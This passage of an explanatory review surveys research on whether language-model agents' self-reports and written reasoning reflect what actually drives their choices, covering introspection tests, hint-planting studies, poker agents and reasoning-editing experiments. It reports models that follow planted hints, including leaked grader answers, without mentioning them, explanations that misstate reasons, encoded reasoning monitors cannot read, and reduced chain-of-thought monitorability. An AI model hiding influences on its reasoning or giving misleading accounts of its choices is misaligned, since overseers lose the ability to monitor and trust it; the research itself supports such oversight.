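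The last two rows cover 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled. When a model chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean, it has to rely on its own assumptions about his tastes. Training on reports improved accuracy here too, so the benefit extended beyond instilled preferences. But common sense could again explain the result, because the same general knowledge could produce both the choice and the report. The models may also have learned to use the scale better, for instance by giving a negative number to an attribute they prefer to be low.

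### A replication on newer models

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the choices of 100 such characters. Models of every size learned to choose as intended, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report its new preferences with moderate accuracy. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports were negatively correlated with their choices, so relying on them would have been worse than guessing. In the Gemma 4 family, the 31-billion-parameter model reported its preferences accurately, but the much smaller one did not.

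The model also learned to act on the intended preferences before it learned to report them accurately. In another training run of the 32-billion-parameter model, the correlation between choices and intended preferences was 0.82 after 1,000 steps, but the correlation between reports and choices was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The training did not reward accurate reports. An agent can therefore act reliably on a preference it cannot yet report accurately, and testing only its choices would not reveal the problem.

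### Using an explanation to predict the next choice

Ordinary explanations contain no numbers that researchers can compare with attribute weights. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The observer, which is another language model, receives a question, the model's answer and a related question. It predicts the answer to the related question once without the explanation and once with it. Normalised simulatability gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

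$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of the 30 percentage points needed to reach 100%, so NSG is 30%. A value of zero means the explanations don't help, and a negative value means they make the observer less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will resign. In each pair, the related question was a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Averaged over five observers, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Every model's explanations helped on average, but the benefit varied by subject. NSG was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a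 car should hit.

The smallest Qwen3 model's explanations misled all five observers 15.1% of the time, compared with about 6% to 9% for the larger commercial models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so that principle cannot have decided both cases.

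These failures were mostly not attempts to hide a bias. In predictions of people's income, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Random variation in the models' answers was not the main problem either. For Qwen3-32B, it limited NSG to 77.8%, but the measured value was 35.6%.

### Is a model's own explanation better than another's?

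An explanation might help simply because it describes how any sensible model would approach the question. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was consistently more useful:

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
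| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, but the advantage was small. Explanations from another model, which was given only the question and the answer, provided observers with between 88% and 95% of the benefit of the model's own explanations.

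The remaining advantage, too, could arise without a model being able to inspect how it reached a particular answer. If one model has learned that overtime makes employees resign, while others give overtime little importance, that model will tend both to use overtime in its predictions and to mention it in its explanations. Its explanations will predict its behaviour better than another model's would.

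The measured benefit of explanations also depends on the observer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 for yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car. The explanations raised a weaker automatic judge's accuracy at predicting the models' behavior by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. Reasoning written before the answer helped about as much as a justification written afterwards.

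Without explanations, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of questions. This is worse than a coin toss, probably because the judge could decline to guess, so some of the improvement with explanations may come from more guesses rather than better ones. Human participants, who always had to guess, also predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately with explanations. The evidence that explanations are useful does not come only from automatic judges, but a single figure for how useful they are would be misleading.

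### Reports about general tendencies

Developers might also want to ask an agent in advance whether it will be cautious or honest. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about their attitudes and intentions towards a specific task, then had them do the task. For example, one questionnaire statement for a card game was about intending to flip cards carefully. The table gives the average correlation between reports and behaviour when both were in the same conversation and when they were in separate ones.

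| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping stated confidence accurate | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Resisting pressure to agree | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the task about pressure to agree, the correlation between the model's self-reports and its behaviour disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations. The reports were fairly consistent between conversations (a correlation of 0.59), but the behaviour was not (−0.02). The questionnaire had apparently influenced what the model did next. An agent that has just written that it resists pressure has that statement in its context when the pressure comes, so if it then resists, that is poor evidence that it would have resisted without the questionnaire.

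When reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between them. Giving models a character to play made their reports more consistent but did not make their behaviour match those reports. Answers to standard questions about the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness, predicted almost nothing about behaviour, even within one conversation.

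These correlations compare runs of one model under different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random its output is. A model that behaved the same way in every run could describe itself perfectly and still show no correlation. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing average reports with average behaviour across 25 models. They adapted items from psychological questionnaires into statements about the advice a model gives, then turned each statement into realistic dilemmas with two courses of action.

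All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the dilemmas. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the self-ratings than it seems, because the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, and a generally cautious adviser could reasonably recommend quick action in many of them. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models were more impulsive than others, which is a stronger reason to doubt them.

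Plunkett and colleagues' results probably differ largely because they asked about the same attributes and the same kind of decision that they used to measure behaviour. A model may behave differently across the many situations that "impulsive" covers, so it may have no single tendency to report. Asking a shopping agent how it weighs price against rating for kettles would be a better way to find out whether it will overspend than asking whether it is frugal, and testing it would be better still.

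### Access or a learned self-description

An agent's report of its reasons may be accurate because it draws on the same internal state that drives the agent's choices, or because training gave the agent a separate self-description that happens to be true, much as a person can know their blood type without sensing it. If further training changes the agent's preferences, a report that draws on those preferences should change too, but a separate description may become outdated.

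Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit either account, because training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences. The same question applies to an earlier experiment they describe. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking.

A model can learn to describe its own behavior without separate training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B learned to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. When asked what its first word would be, the model could often give the right one, although its training had never included that question. It may simply have carried over the link between each question and its assigned word, without examining its own state.

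Binder and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate self-knowledge by comparing models with each other. As Plunkett and colleagues explain, Binder's team fine-tuned models to predict how they would respond to a prompt, and each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. But a model could do this by internally computing its response and then reporting the requested property, such as whether the response would be a city, without having any information about why it would respond that way.

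### Detecting a change to the internal state

Researchers at Anthropic tried to test models' access to their own internal states more directly, in experiments first reported in 2025 and described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They added a pattern representing a concept to a Claude model's internal state and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and identified its subject as text in all capitals.

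Trials without an injection are essential, because a model that always claimed to notice something would be right on every trial with one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test and tells the model that half the trials are controls. A model that correctly detects an injection may still invent details about it. Claude also described the injected thought as "overly intense", which may be an embellishment prompted by the question, according to the Anthropic paper.

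Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such results do not establish that a model monitors its own state. An injection makes the state unusual, so a model might detect only that something is odd. They added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its internal state. Four open-weight models often classified these as injections, even when told explicitly how the two kinds of trial differ. The Claude models might have done better, but the researchers could not run this test on them because outsiders cannot access their internal states.

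Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own internal states. In one, the model saw labelled sentences about everyday behaviour and then had to label new ones. A simple classifier that received only the initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model. When they removed the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it could achieve by always choosing the most common label. Success on the original task therefore required nothing beyond the text.

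Training can improve performance on these tests. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that models with 1 billion parameters did no better than chance at detecting disturbances to their internal states, while models with 2 to 3 billion did better and larger ones generally improved further. Its method trains a model to identify which sentence was affected by a disturbance. But Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one test instead of revealing a general ability. Detecting an artificial disturbance also differs from identifying which attribute determined a purchase.

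### Do reports and choices use the same parts of the network?

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause inside the network. They had trained their models by adding small sets of weights, called adapters, while keeping the original weights fixed. Removing the adapters layer by layer showed where training had stored the new preferences. In the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier once reports had become accurate. The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use preferences only if an earlier layer supplies them.

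To test this, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, varying which of its 40 layers could change. The model could not report its preferences accurately when they trained every layer, but its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Where training stores a preference can therefore affect whether the model can describe it, even if the model chooses well in both cases.

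They then created 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the choices of a single new character. All 64 models chose well, but only one in each pair reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the adapter contributed to its choices and to its reports. If $c$ and $r$ are the resulting lists of contributions, their similarity is

$$\frac{c \cdot r}{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}$$

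A similarity of 1 would mean that choices and reports relied on the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 would mean that the two patterns were unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others.

This is the best evidence here that accurate reports can draw on the same information as choices, but it is limited to one kind of artificial preference. All the accurate models in the comparison were built on the later training stage of the 32-billion-parameter model, and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so some other effect of longer training might explain part of the difference in similarity.

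Even a report that draws directly on a stored preference can give the wrong reason for a particular purchase. Suppose a shopping agent normally gives ratings a large weight, and its reports use that same stored weight. If two kettles have equal ratings and the agent buys one because it is in the first tab, it would still cite the rating. To cite the tab order, it would need information about how it made that particular choice, and none of these experiments on preferences tests whether a model has that information.

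## Does the reasoning an agent writes before acting determine the action?

Reasoning that an agent writes before acting, unlike a reason it gives afterwards, can influence the action. Suppose a shopping agent writes, "Kettle A has the better rating, but reviewers report a leaking lid. A leak matters more than a small difference in rating, so B is better." It then puts a kettle in the cart. We can ask whether the text mentions the inputs that affected the choice, whether "B is better" follows from the sentences before it, and whether the agent chooses B. Even if the argument is valid and the agent chooses B, the text may still omit an input that affected the choice.

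### Planting a hint

Researchers test whether a model's reasoning mentions the inputs that mattered by planting an input whose effect they can measure. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. Among the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option, they count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

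Turpin, Michael and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they used cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, or an opinion attributed to an authority. The cues systematically changed models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of whether the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. If it does, prompts that lead to equivalent reasoning should also lead to the same answer. But a cue can change the reasoning without being mentioned in it, so the test holds the reasoning only approximately constant.

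In 2025, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. According to Young, the same work also found that when reinforcement learning made models use hints more, the models mentioned those hints in less than 2% of cases.

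Some answers would have switched without the hint, so Chen's team corrected for chance. Suppose 30 answers switch to the hinted option and 10 switch to each of the other options. About 10 of the 30 switches are then probably due to chance, leaving about 20 due to the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 cases, the raw mention rate is 12/30, or 40%, but the corrected rate is 12/20, or 60%.

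### How often open-weight models mention the hint

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions and hints that always favoured a wrong answer. The five hints that consisted of added text changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning in these runs openly depended on the hint. It did in 69.7% of them, a figure not corrected for chance. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

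In a second method, Young counted any reasoning that contained a telling phrase and sent only the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Switched answers | Mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
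| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results of the two methods differ most for the professor. The second method requires only a phrase such as "the professor said", whereas in the first, Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the argument relied on the professor. The models apparently often mentioned the professor's opinion and then presented their answer as the result of independent analysis. Whether that counts as stating what drove the answer depends on the purpose, because it would alert a person to a possible influence but misrepresent how much it mattered.

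A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but an answer may also omit the hint because it is short and leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

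### Do newer models still follow hints?

The test works only if the hints change the model's answers. In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings "essentially not at all". In its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful.

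A 2026 replication disputed this. All 30 models it tested, including ten Claude models, still switched to hinted answers. The newer Claude models did so less than the older ones but much more than Anthropic's description suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often followed a correct hint on a question it had previously got wrong. It followed incorrect hints much less often, and mainly when the prompt appeared to leak the grading code.

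The test therefore still produces cases to study, but the result depends on whether the hints are correct. In every model, the reasoning was more likely to mention and rely on a hint when the hint was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference arises because a model that switches to the right answer may have solved the question itself on the second attempt, in which case the hint had no influence to report. When the researchers removed questions that a model ever answered correctly without a hint, the median difference fell to 19 points. Most models had only a few dozen usable questions with correct hints.

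Newer models were not consistently more open about using hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, the companies behind many of the newest models release only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out mentions of the hints.

The choice of judge also affects the measured rate, so an apparent improvement between two studies may come from a change of judge. Young reported a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% that Chen's team reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, an updated model or a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. In the replication, Claude 3 Opus rated much less of the reasoning as faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, and its rate was close to the 39%.

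### Influence through reasoning that omits the hint

People disagree about what it means when a chain of thought doesn't mention a factor. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of how a model reached its answer. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

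Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that written reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short narrative cannot include everything that happens in a network. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and in every setting the hint test classified at least 80% of the relevant reasoning as unfaithful. When they replaced this reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In those cases, the reasoning had affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

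They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the original question and $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning written in response. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects for a question are

$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

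For example, suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 0.10 when the model is given the question without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote for that version. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving the hint out but substituting the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the hint raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three models on all three sets of questions, using only reasoning that did not mention the hint. Such reasoning therefore affects the answer, rather than only justifying one the model has already settled on.

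This is good evidence that the text affects the answer, but not that the text is a good guide to what drove the answer. Suppose the order of the tabs leads an agent to write a one-sided case for kettle A, and that case makes it buy A. A shopper who read the text would not learn that the agent would have bought a different kettle if the tabs had been swapped.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it were sampled more times. They generated 128 samples per question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ samples with the hinted answer mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this probability was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. With hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, more samples hardly raised the probability. They interpret the increase for the professor hint as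 a sign of incomplete reporting. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of samples would have a $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$ chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples. Someone who monitors an agent usually has only the one text written before the action.

The model that judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint was also unreliable. When Zaman and Srivastava checked it against their own labels, it had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so it produced many false positives and false negatives. They repeated the three-dots test on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

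### Does the action follow the conclusion?

To compare an agent's action with its conclusion, researchers first have to identify the conclusion, which can be hard. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, made this comparison in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker between language-model agents. Some agents had to reason and then write a line such as "DECISION: call" before submitting their action in a separate format. Wang compared the action with this line, and with a conclusion that a program inferred from phrases in the prose, such as "should raise".

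| Model | Action contradicted the tagged decision | Action contradicted the guess from prose | Texts from which the program could guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 26.4% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.0% | 33.3% | 44% |

The program often picked the wrong phrase because the agents considered several actions before choosing one. A researcher with only the guesses might conclude that the agents contradicted themselves in a quarter of their decisions, when they almost never did. DeepSeek's rate comes from fewer than 90 decisions, so the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

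These low rates show that an agent can repeat a decision it has just written unambiguously. A monitor could use the written decision to stop the agent before it acts, but the agent may not have made its choice in that line. Carrying out a decision can also take more than repeating it. In the When2Tool experiments, Llama-3.1-8B announced tool calls but failed to produce valid ones.

### Does the conclusion follow from the reasoning?

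Wang could also check the step from reasoning to conclusion in poker, because a simple rule gives a reference action for each decision. The rule compares equity, the hand's estimated chance of winning, with pot odds, the cost of staying in the hand (calling) divided by the pot after paying it. Wang estimated equity from 500 simulated deals. If the pot contains 15 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/(15 + 10) = 0.40. The rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

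In a separate run of 50 hands, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write its estimates of both numbers, the rule, and its decision. Of its 791 decisions, 60.6% matched the reference action. Wang classified the interpretable errors. In 65%, the agent had plausible numbers and the correct rule but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Another 19% came from a badly wrong estimate of equity, and 16% were close calls.

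In one poker hand, the agent estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25, and correctly calculated that it should raise if its equity was above 0.30. It then wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" that threshold and called. In 97% of the cases where the agent misapplied the rule, the rule required a raise and the agent chose a more passive action. Its average equity estimate in these cases was 0.22 above the threshold for raising. If the agent just had trouble comparing numbers, we would expect errors in both directions, so something else must have made it cautious.

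The agent's decision to break the rule could have reflected sound poker knowledge. When nobody has bet, the pot odds are zero, and the rule calls for a raise with almost any hand. A good player would often check instead, which means staying in without betting. The prompt also dictated the rule's wording, so the agent was contradicting a rule it had copied rather than one it had worked out. Even so, the written reasoning did not determine the decision.

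Wang also found that putting a rule in the prompt didn't improve agreement with the reference actions, and concluded that the difficulty is in applying the rule. The test gives only limited support for this conclusion. The prompt's rule was to "call or raise" whenever equity was above the pot odds, but the reference action was a raise whenever equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. An agent could follow the prompt by calling and still be marked wrong. The prompt also required an action without written reasoning, so the test didn't show whether the rule would help an agent that could reason in writing first.

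The analysis of misapplied rules covers one model in one short run, and requiring the agent to write out each step may have changed how it played. It is reasonable evidence that a conclusion can fail to follow from the reasoning written before it, but the 65% is a share of the agent's interpretable errors, not of all its decisions.

### Editing a step in the reasoning

A model's answer may match its written reasoning without depending on it. For example, the model could fill in a checklist, ignore it and reach the matching answer directly from the question. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by editing the written reasoning and asking the model for its final answer again.

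The researchers chose tasks in which the intermediate step fully determines the answer. In one, the model grades a chemistry exam by marking each item of a weighted rubric as true or false and then giving a score. Suppose it marks items worth 3, 2 and 2 points as true and gives a score of 7. If the researchers change one of the two-point items to false, the score should be 5. If the model still answers 7, its original score matched the rubric marks but did not depend on them.

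The table shows average results for 12 models with about 2 to 235 billion parameters, calculated from the results for each model.

| Task | Edited step | Answer matched the original step | Answer matched both the original and the edited step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against tables | Database query | 29% | 22% |
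| Predicting a program's output | Record of variable values | 46% | 23% |

The rubric mattered most to the strongest models, which needed it to calculate the score. Llama-3.1-70B's score matched its own rubric in 70% of cases, and matched the rubric both before and after it was edited in 64%. In the programming task, stronger models relied less on what they had written. The output of Qwen3-235B, the largest model, matched its own record of the variables in 74% of cases, but matched the record both before and after it was edited in only 16%. The model could apparently work out the output from the program itself, so it had little need for the record.

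Ignoring an edit can be the right response. Some edits introduced errors, and the standard prompt did not warn the model that someone might change its work. A model that detects an error and returns to the original question may give a better answer, even though its written step doesn't control that answer.

The models usually followed edits that made a correct step wrong more often than edits that made a wrong step right. A doctor who corrected an item on an agent's diagnostic checklist could therefore see no change in the diagnosis. But the corrections necessarily came from questions on which the model had made an error. Those questions were probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

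### Handing the final step to a tool

The models often had to calculate the answer from the written step, and they might have failed because the calculation was difficult. Somov and colleagues therefore gave eight of the models an external program to do the calculation. In the grading task, the model only had to pass the rubric entries to the program, which added up the points. With the program, the gap between the last two columns of the table fell below 3 percentage points for most combinations of model and task.

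Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation. That is plausible for the rubrics, but it doesn't explain why the larger Qwen models did so badly in the programming task. For that task, they suggest that the models were bypassing the written record and that the tool blocked this shortcut. The result fits both explanations, because the tool removes the calculation and the shortcut at the same time. With the tool, the model only has to copy the edited step, and the program's output counts as the answer.

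The experiment shows how designers can make an agent's action depend on what it writes. A shopping agent could list the price and rating of each kettle and pass the list to a program that applies the user's preferences. Changing a rating in the list would then change the purchase whenever it changed which kettle best fit those preferences. The agent could still fill in the list incorrectly or list the wrong kettles.

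Stronger instructions were much less reliable. When the prompt told Qwen3-8B to treat the edited step as the most authoritative evidence, the share of cases matching both steps rose from 52% to 63% in grading but fell from 31% to 21% in claim checking. Somov and colleagues also trained the model to prefer answers that followed an edited step over answers that ignored it. This raised the share to 73% in grading. In claim checking, the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but the share matching both steps was 29%, slightly lower than before. Training can therefore make a model much more accurate without making its answers depend more on the steps it writes.

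### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Another approach is to change the answer to fit the explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a question in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. Its explanations never cited gender, but it chose the woman in 74% of trials, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%.

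Their method uses a second model to list the details in the question and identify those that the explanation did not give as reasons for the answer. The method then deletes these details from the question, without editing the original reasoning, and asks the first model again in a new conversation. In the nursing example, it would delete the candidates' genders, so gender could not affect the second answer through the deleted words.

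The method worked well on questions with planted hints. The correlation between how much each part of a question affected the answer and how often the explanation credited that part rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The method also scored a perfect 1 on the hint test, but that score was guaranteed because the method removes any hint the explanation doesn't credit, so only credited hints can change the answer.

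The benefit was less clear on questions designed to elicit social biases. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B but barely changed for Qwen3.5-9B (0.78 to 0.79), and the uncertainty ranges overlapped for all three models tested. Qwen3.5-9B tended to credit different details each time it answered the same question, so the details the method removed also varied. Some of the remaining details then began to influence the answer without being mentioned in the explanation.

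Removal can also delete useful information that the model used but left out of its explanation. It does not correct explanations that cite factors with no effect. A deleted detail may still be inferred from another, as when a first name indicates gender. For a shopping agent, deleting words from the product pages would not remove any effect of the tab order.

### When the task requires written reasoning

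In a hint test, a model can follow a remark that the answer is C without writing anything about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025) argues that such tests do not show that reasoning is useless for monitoring. It compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps a model remember intermediate results and plan. If a model cannot complete a task without the scratchpad, the steps it needs should appear there, even if other influences do not.

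For example, an agent may be unable to compare 20 kettles on price, delivery date and warranty without making notes. Those notes would probably reveal which kettles it considered. They might not reveal a slight preference for the kettle in the first tab, which takes no planning. Somov and colleagues' results partly support this argument. The strongest models depended on the rubric when they needed it to calculate a score, but not on the record of variables when they could manage without it.

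The argument is limited because a reader can misunderstand the steps even when the model has to write them down. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that a human monitor cannot interpret. A task may also stop requiring written steps as models improve, so a developer who relies on the scratchpad would need to check regularly whether the model can do the dangerous part of a task without it.

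Monitorability is how well an observer can detect important behaviour from a model's reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors', according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

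## How do agents compare with people?

People also leave much of the available information unused and give reasons that don't always match what drove their choices. Psychologists and economists have studied both habits for decades, mostly with simple choices whose options and costs the experimenter controls. Researchers can now give language-model agents some of the same choices and compare how agents and people gather information. It is harder to compare how well agents and people know their own reasons, because few experiments ask both the same question.

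### Three accounts of human attention

Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, treats ignorance as a choice. A shopper could learn everything about two kettles, but learning takes effort, so the shopper learns only as much as is worthwhile. The theory measures learning by mutual information, which is how much a person's choices depend on the true state of the options. The shopper maximises

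$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega)] - \kappa\, I(\omega; a)$$

where $u(a,\omega)$ is the value of option $a$ when the true state is $\omega$, $I$ is the mutual information and $\kappa$ is the cost of each unit of it. Matějka and McKay derived the resulting choice rule in 2015. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, write it as

$$P(a \mid \omega) = \frac{P(a)\, e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}}{\sum_{a'} P(a')\, e^{u(a',\omega)/\kappa}}$$

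Here $P(a)$ is how often the person chooses $a$ overall, averaged over all the possible states.

Suppose one kettle is worth 1 and the other 0, and the shopper initially thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. The $P(a)$ terms are then equal and cancel. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the shopper buys the better kettle with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$. With $\kappa = 2$, the probability is $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+1) \approx 0.62$. Knowing for certain which kettle is better would take one bit of information. The shopper acquires about 0.47 bits when $\kappa = 0.5$ and about 0.04 bits when $\kappa = 2$.

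Prior beliefs can have a large effect on choices when information takes effort to get. If the shopper with $\kappa = 2$ starts out 60% sure that kettle A is better, the best strategy is to buy A 94% of the time when it is better and 86% when it is worse. A shopper who starts out more than 62% sure should buy A without looking.

The attentional drift-diffusion model describes what happens while a person is looking. Krajbich and colleagues introduced it in 2010 with an experiment that *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* summarises. People rated 70 snacks and then chose between pairs of them. They more often chose the snack they had looked at longer, even when they had given both the same rating. In the model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of the snacks, and the snack the person isn't looking at counts for less. If $r_L$ and $r_R$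 are the ratings of the left and right snacks, the evidence for the left one changes at each moment by

$$d\,(r_L - \theta r_R) + \text{noise} \quad \text{or} \quad d\,(\theta r_L - r_R) + \text{noise}$$

depending on whether the person is looking left or right. The constant $d$ sets the speed, and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the discount on the other snack.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.3 and a person rates the left snack 5 and the right snack 6. Looking left moves the evidence by 3.2$d$ towards the left snack, and looking right moves it by 4.5$d$ towards the right one. If the person looks at each for the same amount of time, the evidence drifts towards the right snack. If they spend 60% of the time looking left, the average drift is 0.6 × 3.2$d$ − 0.4 × 4.5$d$ = 0.12$d$ towards the left snack, so they are slightly more likely to choose it even though they rated it lower.

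Attention can influence people's choices, though people might also look longer at what they already prefer. To test for this influence, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, manipulated people's attention while they made simple visual judgements. The manipulation biased their choices as the model predicts.

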